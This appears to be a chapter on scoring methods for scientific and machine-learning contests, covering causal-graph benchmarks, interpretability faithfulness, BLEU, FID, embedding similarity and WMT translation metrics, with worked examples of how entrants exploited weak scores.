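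Teams received measurements over time of about 45 proteins in four breast cancer cell lines, each under eight stimuli, for a total of 32 contexts. Some of the cells had received drugs that block particular proteins. The organisers held back the data for one more drug, which blocks the protein mTOR. Teams submitted a graph for each context, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for every possible arrow. They knew the test would involve new interventions, but not which ones or how many.

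For each context, the organisers scored a graph like this:

1. They listed the proteins whose level changed under the mTOR drug, using a statistical test and a minimum size of change.
2. They kept only the arrows above some confidence threshold and listed every protein that could be reached from mTOR along them.
3. They counted how many proteins on the second list were also on the first, and how many were not.
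4. They repeated this at every threshold and computed the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which plots correct against false inclusions.

The AUROC is the chance that, as the threshold falls, a protein that really changed joins the list before one that didn't. A perfect graph scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. The organisers ranked the teams within each context and averaged each team's ranks. They left out two contexts in which no team did significantly better than chance.

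Suppose the only proteins besides mTOR are A, B, C and D, and the drug changes only A and B. A team submits mTOR→A with confidence 0.9, mTOR→C with 0.7, A→B with 0.6 and C→D with 0.2. As the threshold falls, the proteins join the list in the order A, C, B, D. The changed protein comes first in three of the four pairs of one changed and one unchanged protein, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Suppose a rival team reverses the chain and submits mTOR→B with 0.9 and B→A with 0.6. It also scores 0.75, although at most one of the two teams can be right about the order. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't separate direct effects from indirect ones. A graph of 45 proteins has 1,980 possible arrows, and the experiment provides at most 44 facts per context for checking them. Arrows that can't be reached from mTOR don't affect the score.

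This is also why the organisers had to keep the drug secret. A team that knew the target could have drawn arrows from mTOR to every protein it expected to change and left the rest of the graph blank.

### How much the data added

In this part of the contest, 74 teams submitted more than 2,000 graphs. The organisers also scored 100,000 random graphs to find out how well a graph could score by chance. Eight teams did significantly better than chance in at least half the contexts. Hill and colleagues conclude that inferring causal graphs in such complex cells may be feasible, and by "feasible" they mean doing significantly better than chance.

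Chance is an easy baseline to beat. The runner-up happened to provide a harder one, because it ignored the measurements and built its graph from a database of published pathways.

| Entry | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average of the teams' graphs | 0.80 |
| Average of ten graphs from prior knowledge | 0.79 |
| Winner: published pathways and the contest data | 0.78 |
| Runner-up: published pathways only | 0.77 |
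| Best entry without published pathways | 0.71 |
| Random graph | about 0.50 |

The winner used the runner-up's graph as its starting point, so its analysis of the data added only about 0.01 to the score. When the organisers removed half the proteins at random and scored again, the winner stayed ahead in 76% of trials. Another team started from the same graph and came 43rd, so a poor analysis could make the result much worse.

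Whether this is a fault depends on the challenge's goal. A biologist who wants the best available graph has no reason to object to one taken from the literature. But if the organisers want to know which methods learn causes from data, an entry that uses no data shouldn't come second. A companion task partly addressed this by using simulated data and hiding the protein names, so that published pathways were no help. FunChisq, which did best on the real cells among methods without prior knowledge, won that task.

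The pairing also gives some evidence on whether performance in simulated contests predicts performance on real data. Scores on the two tasks correlated at only 0.35 across all teams, but at 0.68 among teams that used no prior knowledge.

Simple entries did even better in a second part of the contest, where teams predicted protein levels under drugs they hadn't seen. The two highest-ranked teams just averaged values from the training data. Hill and colleagues suspect that a weakness in the scoring measure, root mean square error, is partly responsible for this result.

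Cokelaer, Bansal and colleagues (2016) later put the scoring code into *DREAMTools*, a free software package, so anyone can score a new method on the old test. These later scores are less trustworthy than the originals because a new method's developer may already have seen the answers.

### CausalBench: thousands of gene pairs

One drug tests only a small part of a graph. Gene editing lets biologists turn down hundreds of genes one at a time and measure the other genes in each cell. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) used two such experiments to build *CausalBench*, a standing benchmark. Biologists turned down 622 genes in one experiment and 383 in the other. Each experiment covers about 163,000 cells, a fifth of which are held out for scoring.

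An entry is a list of arrows between genes. Two numbers describe its quality. The first is the average strength of the arrows. For an arrow from gene $i$ to gene $j$, compare the levels of $j$ in cells where $i$ was turned down with its levels in untouched cells. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other, so if every cell's level shifts by 2 units, the distance is 2. For a list $G$ of arrows,

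$$\text{mean Wasserstein} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{(i,j)\in G} W_1\big(P^{\,i\text{ turned down}}(x_j),\; P^{\,\text{untouched}}(x_j)\big).$$

The second is the false omission rate, which measures effects the entry left out. The scoring program samples pairs of genes with no path between them in the submitted graph and tests whether turning down the first changes the second. The rate is the share of these pairs for which it finds an effect. Even a perfect graph gets about 5%, because the test finds an effect that isn't there about that often.

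An entry can win on either number alone without doing the task. In an invented example with 100 pairs, 5 have a strong effect (a distance of 2), 15 have a weak one (0.4), and 80 have none, though noise gives them a distance of 0.05. In this example, there are no indirect paths and the test detects every real effect.

| Entry | Mean Wasserstein (higher is better) | False omission rate (lower is better) |
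|---|---|---|
| One strong arrow | 2.0 | 23% |
| All 20 real arrows | 0.8 | 5% |
| All 100 arrows | 0.2 | Undefined: no omitted pairs to test |

The correct graph ranks second on the first measure. Organisers who use these two scores need to fix the number of arrows or decide in advance how to weigh one score against the other.

The main result was that, on the real cells, methods that use data from interventions had no clear advantage over methods that use only data from untouched cells. In theory they should do better, and in simulations they do. The top method in one experiment was GRNBoost, which measures only how well each gene predicts another. In the other it was Sortnregress, a simple method that exploits differences in how much each gene varies. DCDI-G, which does use interventions, came second in one experiment and third in the other.

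A contest followed in 2023. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning entries improved greatly on the earlier methods and made better use of the interventions. Such a score encourages methods that imitate the scoring test, and BetterBoost, one of the best entries, is an example. For each pair of genes, it tests whether turning down the first shifted the second in the training cells, and it ranks the arrows mainly by the result. The scoring program then makes nearly the same comparison on held-out cells.

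That is legitimate, and useful to someone who wants a list of strong effects. But when the training data already include cells with the same gene turned down, the held-out cells mostly show that a measured effect repeats. HPN-DREAM was a stricter test because its teams had never seen data on the mTOR drug. Both CausalBench and HPN-DREAM can also credit an indirect effect as a direct one. If gene A acts on B and B acts on C, an arrow straight from A to C earns credit, though Chevalley and colleagues expect direct effects to be stronger.

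The approach works outside biology too. CodaLab's *NeurIPS 2022 CausalML Challenge* (2022) describes a contest on school learning, in which teams had to infer which topics help pupils learn which others. The answers for real pupils came from A/B tests, which give different groups different material, and the organisers scored only the links between topics that a test had covered. They also banned hard-coded predictions, so a team couldn't submit an experienced teacher's opinion, whereas HPN-DREAM had allowed the equivalent.

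### Faithfulness: keeping only the named parts of a network

Researchers who study neural networks can intervene far more freely than biologists, because they can switch off any part of a network and run it again. A common form of explanation is a circuit, a small set of components and connections that supposedly produces some behaviour. If it does, the behaviour should survive when everything outside the circuit is switched off, and a metric called faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains.

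Suppose a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Let $m$ be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", averaged over many such sentences. Write $N$ for the whole network, $C$ for the circuit and $\varnothing$ for the network with every component switched off. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

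If the whole network scores 4.0, the circuit 3.3 and the empty network 0.5, faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80.

A researcher can switch off a component by replacing its output with zero, with its average over many sentences, or with its output on a sentence where the names are swapped. The last option pushes the network towards "John". The empty network might then score −4.0 and the same circuit 1.0, which gives a faithfulness of 5.0 / 8.0, or about 0.63. Two teams that use different replacements can't compare their results, so a contest has to specify one.

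Mueller, Geiger and colleagues standardised such choices in 2025 in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks scores circuits. A method ranks the connections in a network, and the benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from a tiny share of the connections to all of them. The track's two scores are the area under the curve of faithfulness against size and the area between that curve and 1.

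The two scores can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1. Some components lower the network's preference for the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out prefers "Mary" more strongly than the full network does. Suppose that at three equally weighted circuit sizes, method A has a faithfulness of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, and method B has 0.8, 1.5 and 1.0. B has the higher average, 1.10 against 0.83, but A is closer to the network's behaviour, with an average distance from 1 of 0.17 against 0.23. Average faithfulness suits someone looking for the parts that help with a task, while average distance from 1 suits someone who wants to know what the network does.

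The other track tests a claim about where a network stores some intermediate quantity. For example, the claim might be that certain internal numbers hold the carried 1 when a network adds 27 and 35. A scorer can test this by replacing those numbers with the ones from a run on 21 + 34, where nothing is carried. If the claim is right, the network should now answer 52 instead of 62. This test is demanding because the network has to give the particular wrong answer that the claim implies.

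The best circuit-finding methods that Mueller and colleagues compared either estimated each connection's effect on the output or learned which connections to keep. A method trained on labelled examples was best at finding where a network stores a given quantity. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into meaningful pieces, did no better than the raw neurons.

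BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used the benchmark for a shared task later that year. Three teams entered eight methods for circuits, and one team entered two methods for stored quantities. Entrants improved on the earlier circuit results, partly by combining several methods. So few teams entered that the results give only a rough idea of what the field could do, even in 2025.

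### Random circuits and human understanding

The whole network, submitted as its own explanation, has a faithfulness of 1. Any score for circuits therefore has to take size into account, and even then a large circuit may do well by chance. Suppose a team's circuit keeps 60% of the connections and has a faithfulness of 0.95. If random circuits of that size average 0.85, the team has found very little. A circuit with 5% of the connections and a faithfulness of 0.70 is much more impressive if random circuits of that size average 0.02. Organisers can follow HPN-DREAM and score many random entries of each size.

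A faithful circuit may also be only one of several. Networks often have backup components that can do the same job, so two teams could submit circuits with nothing in common and both score 0.90. Running the network without the circuit helps detect this. In the example with Mary and John, if the rest of the network still scores 2.25, it keeps half the behaviour without any of the parts that supposedly explain it. The benchmark also includes a small network trained to follow a known circuit, and in that network a script can check the connections directly.

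None of these tests involves a person, so a list of 3,000 connections can have a faithfulness of 0.98 and still leave its reader with no idea how the network picks the right name. Teams usually also explain what the circuit's parts do, for instance that one component detects the repeated name and another suppresses it. Faithfulness tests only the list of parts, so a wrong explanation doesn't lower a team's score.

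If the goal is human understanding, organisers can give volunteers the explanation and ask them to predict what the network will do with new sentences, or after a component is removed. A second group sees only examples of the network's behaviour, and a third gets a polished explanation of a different network. If the first group is right 74% of the time and the other two are right 73% of the time, volunteers learned almost nothing from the explanation, however convincing they found it. This test needs new volunteers for every entry, so it suits a final round better than a daily leaderboard.

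### When an explanation is scored as a prediction

Testing an output's consequences gives organisers most of what held-out answers provide in a prediction task. But the score then applies to an explanation's predictions, and different explanations can lead to the same predictions, as with the reversed chain of proteins.

Some scientists would not score explanations at all. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*, a report on an earlier round of DREAM, describes an argument made at the series' second conference that "only that which can be measured should be predicted". The critics said that a network of proteins is itself a model, so scoring one may be counterproductive when nobody knows the truth. The organisers partly agreed and added tasks in which teams predicted measurements. They kept the network tasks because biologists kept publishing networks and claiming that their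 methods could find them.

A network with causally wrong arrows can still score well when networks are judged by how well they predict measurements. Hill and colleagues point out that this could happen in an earlier DREAM contest on cancer signalling, which scored networks by their error on test data, with a penalty related to the number of arrows. HPN-DREAM was a compromise in which teams had to submit a graph and the organisers chose which consequence of it to test.

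Daoud and Dubhashi (2020), in *Statistical modeling*, are more optimistic about merging prediction and causal inference. They argue that researchers increasingly combine the two, and that the distinction between them, taken to its limit, disappears. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2019), in *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right*, think the distinction is urgent. They accept that causal inference is a kind of prediction, but of what would happen if the world were different. For example, a program that predicts deaths from heart failure may rely on whether a patient has been in hospital before, but that doesn't mean keeping patients out of hospital would save lives.

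Their argument for stated assumptions starts from Hernán's point about the 2016 contest, that an analyst can't tell from the data which variables to adjust for and has to decide from knowledge of the subject. Suppose the question is whether smoking in pregnancy raises infant mortality. Smoking lowers birth weight, and among low-weight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often. An automatic procedure that adjusts for birth weight can therefore suggest that smoking protects these babies. Hernán and colleagues conclude that no measure computed from such data can show how accurate a causal estimate is. Their students compete to build the best predictive model, then learn that a similar contest for causal estimates is impossible because nobody could rank the entries automatically.

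HPN-DREAM and CausalBench are consistent with this, because their organisers had experiments to score against. Many entrants to the CausalBench contest had no background in biology. That would be worrying in a study of smoking, but it did little harm here because interventions could show when a proposed causal link was wrong. Hernán and colleagues make a similar exception for the board game Go, where a program knows the rules and can try any move.

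Scoring against an experiment still relies on assumptions. HPN-DREAM's answer key assumed that the drug blocked mTOR and little else. If it had also blocked a second protein, the key would have included that protein's effects, and a correct graph would have lost points. Hill and colleagues say the evidence suggests the drug was specific enough. The key also assumed that everything downstream of mTOR would change measurably within four hours. The ranking is based on a single drug, so other drugs might have produced a different one.

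Organisers should publish assumptions of this kind with the scoring rule, and ask each team to submit its own before the results come out. A team might write that its graph holds only for the first four hours, or that an unmeasured protein could account for two of its arrows. Such statements are hard to score, and a losing team will be tempted to use them as excuses. But they help anyone who wants to use the winning graph to choose a different drug, because the score covers only the drug the organisers tested.

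## Scoring generated text and images by their similarity to examples

An experiment can contradict what a graph of proteins implies, but it usually can't test a translation, a chatbot's reply or a picture of a dog, so organisers have to judge the output itself. They can't compare it with a single right answer, because a generation task has many. If five words in a sentence each have three acceptable translations, the sentence has 3⁵ = 243 acceptable versions, even without changing the word order.

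When a task has no single correct answer, most automatic scores measure how closely an entry's output resembles examples of good output, called references. The organisers collect the references and a script does the comparison, so no one has to judge each output by hand. But the script may give a low score to a good output that looks unlike all the references, or a high score to a useless one that shares the features it measures.

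### BLEU: shared words and phrases

BLEU counts how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that appear in the reference, $c$ the length of the translation and $r$ the length of the reference. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)\cdot\left(\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n\right)^{1/N}.$$

$N$ is usually 4, and the script normally pools the counts over the whole test set. The first factor, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of translations that are shorter than the reference. Without it, a system could score well by outputting only the few words most likely to match. Each word also counts as a match only as many times as it appears in the reference, so repeating "the" seven times adds little to the score.

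Suppose the reference is "the train leaves the station at noon". With $N = 2$, three translations score as follows:

| Translation | Words matched | Pairs matched | Brevity penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the train leaves the station at midnight | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 1 | 0.85 |
| the train leaves at noon | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| the service departs at midday | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0.67 | 0 |

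The highest-scoring translation would make a traveller miss the train. The last one is acceptable but scores zero because it shares no pair of words with the reference. Over thousands of sentences, such scoring errors partly cancel out, and adding more references helps because a phrase can match any of them. But the errors don't cancel out for a system that consistently words things differently from the reference translator.

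A system may also translate better than the reference, and it can then lose points for differing from it. In the 2025 WMT translation contest, Kocmi reports, annotators judged human translations alongside the systems' output, and the human translations reached the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. NUScon's organisers avoided the same problem by not scoring spectra against the standard method's result.

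### ConvAI2: a nonsense reply with the best word score

Conversation allows even more right answers than translation. In ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot contest, each bot received a short invented profile, with facts such as "I like to ski", and had to get to know a human partner. In *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) describe first ranking 23 teams by automatic scores on human conversations that the teams hadn't seen.

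One of these scores, the F-score with $\beta = 1$ applied to single words, was similar to BLEU but simpler. Its precision and recall compare the bot's words with those in a person's actual reply, ignoring word order.

During the automatic round, the organisers found that a bot could beat every entry on this measure by always replying "i am you to do and your is like". They had built this reply from several frequent words in the training data. The bot scored 19.6 out of 100 on the test set, and the best entry, from the company Hugging Face, scored 19.5. The gap was wider on the validation set, at 20.5 to 19.1.

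In an invented example, someone asks the bot where it comes from, and the recorded human reply is "i am from texas and i love to hike". The nonsense sentence also has nine words and shares four of them with that reply ("i", "am", "and" and "to"), so it scores 0.44. A sensible reply, "texas, though i moved away last year", shares only two words and scores 0.25.

The nonsense reply beat Hugging Face by only a tenth of a point on the test set, but it shouldn't have come close. Dinan and colleagues ranked each team by its best placing on any of three automatic measures and invited the top seven to a round with human judges. A bot that gave only the nonsense reply would have placed first on word overlap and qualified.

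In the human round, paid workers chatted with each bot and rated how much they had enjoyed it, from 1 to 4. Five of the six finalists had a word-overlap score:

| Team | Word overlap | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| ADAPT Centre | 18.4 | 1.60 |
| Lost in Conversation | 17.8 | 3.11 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 16.9 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 16.0 | 1.92 |

Hugging Face led on all three automatic measures, but Lost in Conversation won the grand prize, and the team with the second-highest overlap came last. The organisers reread a sample of the conversations to find out why people preferred the winner. A common complaint was that Hugging Face's bot asked too many questions. Over 100 conversations it began a reply with a question word 107 times, while people did so 12 times. Each question may have been a plausible next line, and the automatic measures scored one reply at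 a time, so they couldn't detect the habit. Dinan and colleagues call this explanation tentative.

### Fréchet Inception Distance: comparing whole collections

When the task is to invent pictures of dogs, there is no reference for any particular picture. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, therefore compares the whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, turns each image into a list of about 2,000 numbers called features. The script then computes the mean $\mu$ of the features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. For real images $r$ and generated images $g$,

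$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\,(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower score is better. If there were only one feature, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula would reduce to

$$\text{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2.$$

Suppose the feature measures how shaggy a dog looks, and real photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

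| Generated collection | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too shaggy, with normal variety | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Right on average, but all the dogs look alike | 5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Half the dogs at 3, half at 7, none between | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Copies of all the real photographs | 5 | 2 | 0 |

FID is useful in cases like the second row, where each dog might look perfect and a score that rates images one at a time would miss the lack of variety. The third row scores zero despite its odd distribution, because FID compares only means and covariances. The last row also scores zero, although it generates nothing new.

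### Copied dogs in a Kaggle contest

In 2019 Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, ran a contest to generate images of dogs. *On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) describes its design and results. Teams received 20,579 photographs and had to submit programs that generated 10,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. The 924 teams made 11,192 submissions.

The organisers expected entrants to copy the training photographs. They ran each program for at most nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, so that nobody could download more dogs or a trained network. They also changed the score. For each generated image, their script finds the most similar training photograph, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features (1 means the lists point in the same direction). The memorisation distance $s$ is the average of one minus this similarity,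 so a collection of exact copies has a distance of zero. The new score, MiFID, multiplies FID by a penalty when the distance falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{MiFID} = m \cdot \text{FID}, \qquad m = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{s + \epsilon} & \text{if } s < \tau, \\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2. An entry that doesn't copy photographs, with an FID of 60 and a distance of 0.3, keeps its score of 60. An entry that copies them, with an FID of 10 and a distance of 0.1, gets 10 / 0.1 = 100 and loses. But if the entrant distorts the copied photographs until the distance reaches 0.21, the penalty no longer applies. Even if the distortion doubles the FID to 20, the copied entry wins by 40 points.

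Some entrants passed the training photographs through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and the slight loss of detail helped them avoid the penalty. Others cropped or blended photographs or added noise, but these changes generally incurred the penalty.

The most sophisticated method altered a GAN, a common type of image generator. A GAN consists of a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones, and the two normally train in alternation. The entrants first trained the discriminator on the training photographs alone, so it learned to recognise exactly those. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator until it reproduced the photographs. The program still looked like a GAN and got some of the best scores. People argued for a long time about whether to allow it, and the organisers eventually banned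 it.

### How well the memorisation penalty worked

For the final ranking, the organisers replaced Inception with another network, NASNet, which separated copied entries from honest ones more clearly. They set the threshold only after submissions had closed. Most entries then fell into two distinct groups, with a few on the wrong side of the threshold. Entrants could appeal against unfair penalties, and experts read code to catch copying that the score had missed.

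Bai and colleagues estimate that the penalty made this review about five times faster. They still labelled the top 1,000 submissions by hand, which took people who understood generative models. The penalty therefore helped decide which entries to inspect, but it wasn't enough on its own to enforce the rules. Setting the threshold late stopped entrants from tuning their copies to it. But an honest team couldn't be sure beforehand that it would avoid the penalty, so the right to appeal was important.

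The results also raised doubts about using FID to score honest entries. Among 500 of them, the correlation between FID and memorisation distance was above 0.95, so entries with better scores produced images closer to the training photographs. Some correlation makes sense because a realistic dog resembles real dogs. But the correlation was also high among the top 100 submissions, whose quality people could hardly tell apart, so FID may have partly rewarded unintentional copying.

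The choice of network also affected the rankings. Those under Inception and NASNet had a correlation of 0.93, but only one entry was in the top five of both. Each of the top five won $2,000. Honest entries moved by an average of about 95 places out of 500. Bai and colleagues advise caution about published improvements in FID, which are often below 5%. An organiser using this kind of score could compute it with several networks before the contest and treat entries as tied if their order depends on the network.

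### Embeddings and the prompt-recovery contest

BLEU gives no credit for "midday" where the reference has "noon". Comparing embeddings is meant to solve this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, and the model is trained so that the lists for texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. A script can then compare an output $u$ with a reference $v$ by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

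Kaggle used this approach in a 2024 contest on prompt recovery. Entrants saw a text and a version of it that Gemma, a language model from Google, had rewritten. They had to guess the prompt, the instruction that Gemma had received. The organisers cubed the cosine to penalize wrong guesses more heavily:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right)^{3}.$$

A cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 0.73, and a cosine of 0.8 gives 0.51. Yüksel, in *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces*, lists the scores of several guesses when the true prompt is "Convert this text into a sea shanty":

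| Guess | Score |
|---|---|
| Transform this text into a sea shanty. | 0.97 |
| Convert this text into a shanty. | 0.90 |
| Convert this text into a song. | 0.64 |
| Make this text better. | 0.62 |
| Convert this text into song lyrics. | 0.61 |
| Convert this text into rap format. | 0.59 |

The score handles the synonym in the first row well. But "Make this text better", which has nothing to do with music, scores higher than "Convert this text into song lyrics". Vague instructions score fairly high against almost any prompt in the contest.

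Entrants soon exploited this. *Solution Summary*, one entrant's account of the contest, reports that submitting the same sentence for every text scored 0.63. The sentence began "Please improve this text using the writing style with maintaining the original meaning" and then asked for a change of tone. The entrant also trained language models on examples of the task, which scored 0.60 with public data and 0.62 with data the entrant had made. *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* reports that another team scored 0.657, which was 0.059 behind the leaders, so the top score was about 0.716. The best team therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap between the fixed sentence's score and a perfect score.

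A vague guess does well because it can be fairly similar to many prompts at once. Suppose there are four equally common prompts, and one vague sentence has a cosine of 0.8 with each. Each prompt has a cosine of 0.64 with two of the others and 0.28 with the third. Submitting the vague sentence every time scores 0.8³, or 0.51. A team that names a specific prompt scores 1 when right and 0.18 on average when wrong, so it has to be right more than 40% of the time to do better. Without the cube, it would have to be right more than 58% of the time. Cubing therefore reduced the advantage of vague guesses, but the advantage was still large.

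Entrants could also combine the two approaches. *Solution Summary* describes joining the guesses of four models into one long answer, which scored 0.64 on the public leaderboard. Adding the fixed sentence to the end raised the score to 0.66. A person who wanted the original prompt would find the longer answer worse because it contains several contradictory instructions.

Yüksel dropped the requirement that the guess be English. A program filled ten positions one at a time, trying every word fragment in the embedding model's vocabulary and keeping the one with the highest average similarity to a pool of prompts. One result was "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", which scored higher on average than any natural sentence. Yüksel combined this method with a trained model and came 11th out of more than 2,000 competitors.

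Yüksel suggests adding a program that rejects text that isn't valid English. That would stop the meaningless strings, but the fixed sentence would still pass. A deeper fault, according to *Solution Summary*, is that several prompts can lead to the same rewritten text. An entrant who submits "use different words" may lose points because the recorded prompt was "replace beautiful by cute", even though the two texts don't show which prompt Gemma received. The organisers could instead have given each guessed prompt to Gemma and checked whether it produced a similar rewrite. This would take far more computing time and still require a way to compare two texts, but a vague or meaningless prompt would be less likely to pass.

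### Translation metrics that learn from human ratings

Researchers in machine translation have largely replaced BLEU with learned metrics, which are networks trained on past human ratings to predict how a person would rate a new translation. Some compare the translation with a reference, and others compare it only with the original text. A learned metric can score "midday" as a good translation, but a team can train its system to exploit the metric.

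Kocmi and colleagues based the preliminary ranking for WMT 2025 on three learned metrics and two language models asked to judge the translations. The organisers warned that some teams had optimised their systems for these measures. Some had used the judging method as the reward in training. Combining several measures gives limited protection against this, because learned metrics tend to agree with one another.

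Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small system with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. The figures for English to Egyptian Arabic show how it compared with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Measure | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (learned) | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| XCOMET (learned) | 0.388 | 0.267 |
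| MetricX (learned, closer to zero is better) | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| Combined rank (1 is best) | 1.0 | 5.6 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT scored higher than Gemini on all three learned metrics but lower with both language models. The same split appeared for English to Czech, where the judges' scores were closer. For Bhojpuri, a language with little training data, the organisers used only chrF++, which counts shared words and sequences of characters. Gemini came first and Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35, though Shy-hunyuan-MT may also be weak in Bhojpuri.

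The human evaluation reversed the overall result. Kocmi reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system, ahead of the other models in 14 language pairs, and that Shy-hunyuan-MT was considerably worse than the top systems. The split in the automatic scores is consistent with tuning to learned metrics, but it doesn't prove that tuning caused the gap. Company benchmarks can give the same impression. The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high performing translation models* reports that Tencent's Hunyuan translation models scored about 4.7% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on key language pairs.

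In the category for open systems with at most 20 billion parameters, human judges still put Shy-hunyuan-MT in the top group for 10 language pairs. Training on a learned metric can also produce real improvements. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* describes a method that uses a model of translation quality in place of human preferences, and people who compared the results confirmed that the translations had improved. But when organisers use a metric to compare a system tuned to it with one that wasn't, they can't tell how much of the difference is real.

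Similarity scores have other flaws that don't depend on tuning. In the speech part of WMT 2025, teams received videos with automatic transcripts, which contained errors. A system that listened to the video and translated what the speaker actually said could lose points for departing from the transcript. The metrics also scored each paragraph separately, so they couldn't penalize a system for translating a character's name differently from one paragraph to the next.

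### WMT's plans for 2026

WMT's organisers responded by giving automatic scores a smaller role. In 2025 they could afford human evaluation for only about 18 systems per language pair, and they used the automatic ranking to choose them. For 2026, they planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, and not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking (WMT, 2026). To make this affordable, they planned to show judges fewer and fewer translations from systems that were doing badly.

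References also have a smaller role, because many language pairs will have none. According to WMT, the references that do exist are machine translations that people have corrected or a program has selected. This saves money but makes similarity to the reference harder to interpret, since a system may score well by resembling the system that produced the first draft. Teams also receive instructions with each text, such as to use a formal tone, and a translation that ignores them counts as wrong even if it matches the original well.

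WMT now runs a separate contest for automatic metrics. Organisers rank the metrics by how closely their scores correlate with human scores. Findings papers from both contests are on the programme of the WMT conference in Budapest, which WMT lists for 28–29 October 2026.

### Where similarity scores remain useful

Similarity scores work well for finding faults. When WMT's organisers gave CometKiwi untranslated text in place of a translation, it scored the text at 0.23, compared with 0.55 for a human translation and 0.38 for a text that was only half translated. A team that runs such a metric every night will notice if its system has started to skip sentences or leave them in English. Similarly, Dinan and colleagues point out that an untrained chatbot does badly on all their automatic measures. Similarity scores work less well when all the entries are reasonably good and the organisers want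 to know which is best.

These scores also help a team compare two versions of its own system, provided the team doesn't train the system on them. Both versions usually word things similarly, so a bias against that wording affects them about equally. Averages over a large test set are more reliable than scores for single outputs. In WMT 2025, the organisers sorted the systems' translations of each paragraph into ten groups from worst to best, once for each metric. For about 24% of the translations, two metrics disagreed by six groups or more.

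When organisers can't have people judge every entry, they can use an automatic score to remove the weakest. Dinan and colleagues say it would have been very difficult to choose their finalists without one. The cut should be generous. Lost in Conversation, the eventual winner, came sixth in their automatic round, so they would have excluded it if they had invited five teams instead of seven. Organisers can check the cut by sending the judges a few randomly chosen entries from below it.

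Simple overlap scores still have some use. WMT used chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody had established that learned metrics work in those languages, although the organisers acknowledge that chrF++ often correlates poorly with human judgement. Overlap is also a reasonable measure when the task leaves little freedom in wording, as when a translator must use the exact terms in a company's glossary.

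Whichever scoring method they use, organisers should publish the score of the best fixed output and, where copying is possible, the score of copied training data. In the prompt-recovery contest, a reader who knew that giving the same sentence as every answer scored 0.63 would have been much less impressed by a score of 0.66.

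## Using people or AI models as judges

Organisers can use similarity scores to remove weak entries, but to choose among good ones they need judges to decide which output is better. The judges can be members of the public, experts or AI models. All three tend to favour qualities that aren't part of the target, such as length or a friendly tone.

Suppose a hospital holds a contest for programs that write leaflets explaining a diagnosis to patients. The organisers would go through five steps:

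1. Choose judges who can tell whether a leaflet meets the target. Doctors will notice a wrong dose and patients will notice a sentence they can't follow, so this contest needs both.
2. Hide who made each leaflet. Remove the names, use one layout for all the leaflets, and vary the order in which judges see them.
3. Ask judges either to pick the better of two leaflets or to mark each leaflet against a rubric, a written list of criteria with points.
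4. Give some leaflets to two or more judges, who work separately, and measure how often they agree.
5. Combine the verdicts into one number for each team.

No More Marking, which runs school writing assessments in which judges choose the better of two pieces, reports that judges are much more reliable this way than when they mark each piece against a scheme. It has an interest in that finding. Choosing between two leaflets doesn't show whether either is good enough to use, because judges have to pick one even if both give the wrong dose. A rubric can set a minimum standard, but it gives no credit for anything the organisers didn't think to list.

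In the fourth step, a plain percentage of agreement can mislead. Two doctors who each approve 90% of leaflets at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If the two doctors actually agree on 85% of the leaflets, kappa is only 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

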